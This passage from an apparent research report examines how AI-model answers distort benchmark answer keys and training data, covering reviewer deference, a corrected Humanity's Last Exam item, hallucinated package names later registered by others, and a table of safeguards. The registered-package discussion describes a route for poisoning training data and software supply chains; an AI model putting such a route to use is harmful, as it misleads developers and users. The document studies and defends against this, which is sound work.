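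Part of that rise comes from the selection. The team replies, fairly, that the model often had a correct solution to the removed questions, but the accepted answers could contain errors too. Reviewing a random sample of them would show how many.

### Telling a correction from deference

A change to an answer key is a correction if the evidence for it would be just as strong had the model never answered. One of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam passes this test easily. It asks for the ratio

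(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where the angles are those between pairs of stars. The reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative, and −√2 is impossible. The model's answer was 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the reference solution's own algebra led to the same value. The model's answer gave the reviewer a reason to look, but the algebra settled the matter.

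Bonar's defence of *Twigg* fails the same test, because the court record she relied on only repeated her side's citation. A lawyer needs the published decision to confirm a disputed precedent. To confirm a package, a programmer needs a registration that predates the model's claim, and still has to check what the package does.

Different models can make the same mistake. All five models that Churilov tested, for example, invented the same 104 package names. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a calculation that anyone can rerun, or than a computer-checked proof if the problem was stated correctly.

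A benchmark team could also measure how readily its reviewers defer to a model. Suppose they judge 80 real disputes between a model and an answer key, mixed with 20 planted ones in which the key is certainly right. If they wrongly side with the model in five of the planted disputes, their rate of false deference is 25%. Suppose they also change the key in 60 of the real disputes. If they always recognise a faulty key, and k of the 80 keys are faulty, then

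k + 0.25 × (80 − k) = 60

This gives k ≈ 53, so about seven of the 60 changes were probably mistakes. The estimate would be unreliable with only 20 planted disputes, but the team could not make an estimate without planting some.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging each answer by its date | Needs reliable creation dates, and some cases stay undecided | Churilov used it for 2,464 names |
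| A saved copy of a registry | Goes out of date and counts new packages as invented | Spracklen and colleagues trained two models with one |
| An audit of that copy | Somebody has to inspect suspicious packages | Recommended, but not tested against an attack |
| Records of where text came from | Authors and publishers have to keep them from the start | Not tested on adopted errors |
| Labels made without seeing a model's answer | Takes a lot of expert time | Ansari and colleagues came close to this on CritPt |

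A developer needs to inspect only the packages that somebody registered after a model named them. There were 25 in Churilov's sample, whereas PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, too many to audit. Software such as the classifier that Raj and Sahu built could do some of the inspection, at least against careless attackers. Leaving all 25 names out of training would be simpler and would remove very little data.

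Provenance records, which show where a text came from, are harder to obtain. *Context Collapse* recommends using them to filter out synthetic text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies for model collapse assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the text or has reliable labels. Developers who collect text from the public web often have none of these.

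For adopted errors, recording the source of a claim is also more useful than recording the author of the text. A database entry for *Twigg* could state that the case is known only from later documents that cite it, so that readers know to look for the decision before relying on it. Checkers should also use the date a paper was uploaded, because uploaders can backdate papers, as some did on Zenodo.

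Independent labels give the best protection against reviewers who rely on a model, but they are expensive. The Yale team could find specialists for only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems. A typical TheoPhysEval problem takes a leading expert up to a day, so a second independent solution to all 50 could take about 50 working days. GPT-6 Astra solved them for less than $3 each on average. A developer who can't afford independent expert labels for everything could get them for a random sample and compare them with labels from reviewers who saw the model's answers. The difference would estimate how much those reviewers rely on the model.

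Once a model's advice has changed an outcome, even perfectly independent labels can't recover what would have happened without the advice. If doctors withhold radiotherapy on a model's advice and the patient dies, a reviewer who has never seen the prediction will still record a death.
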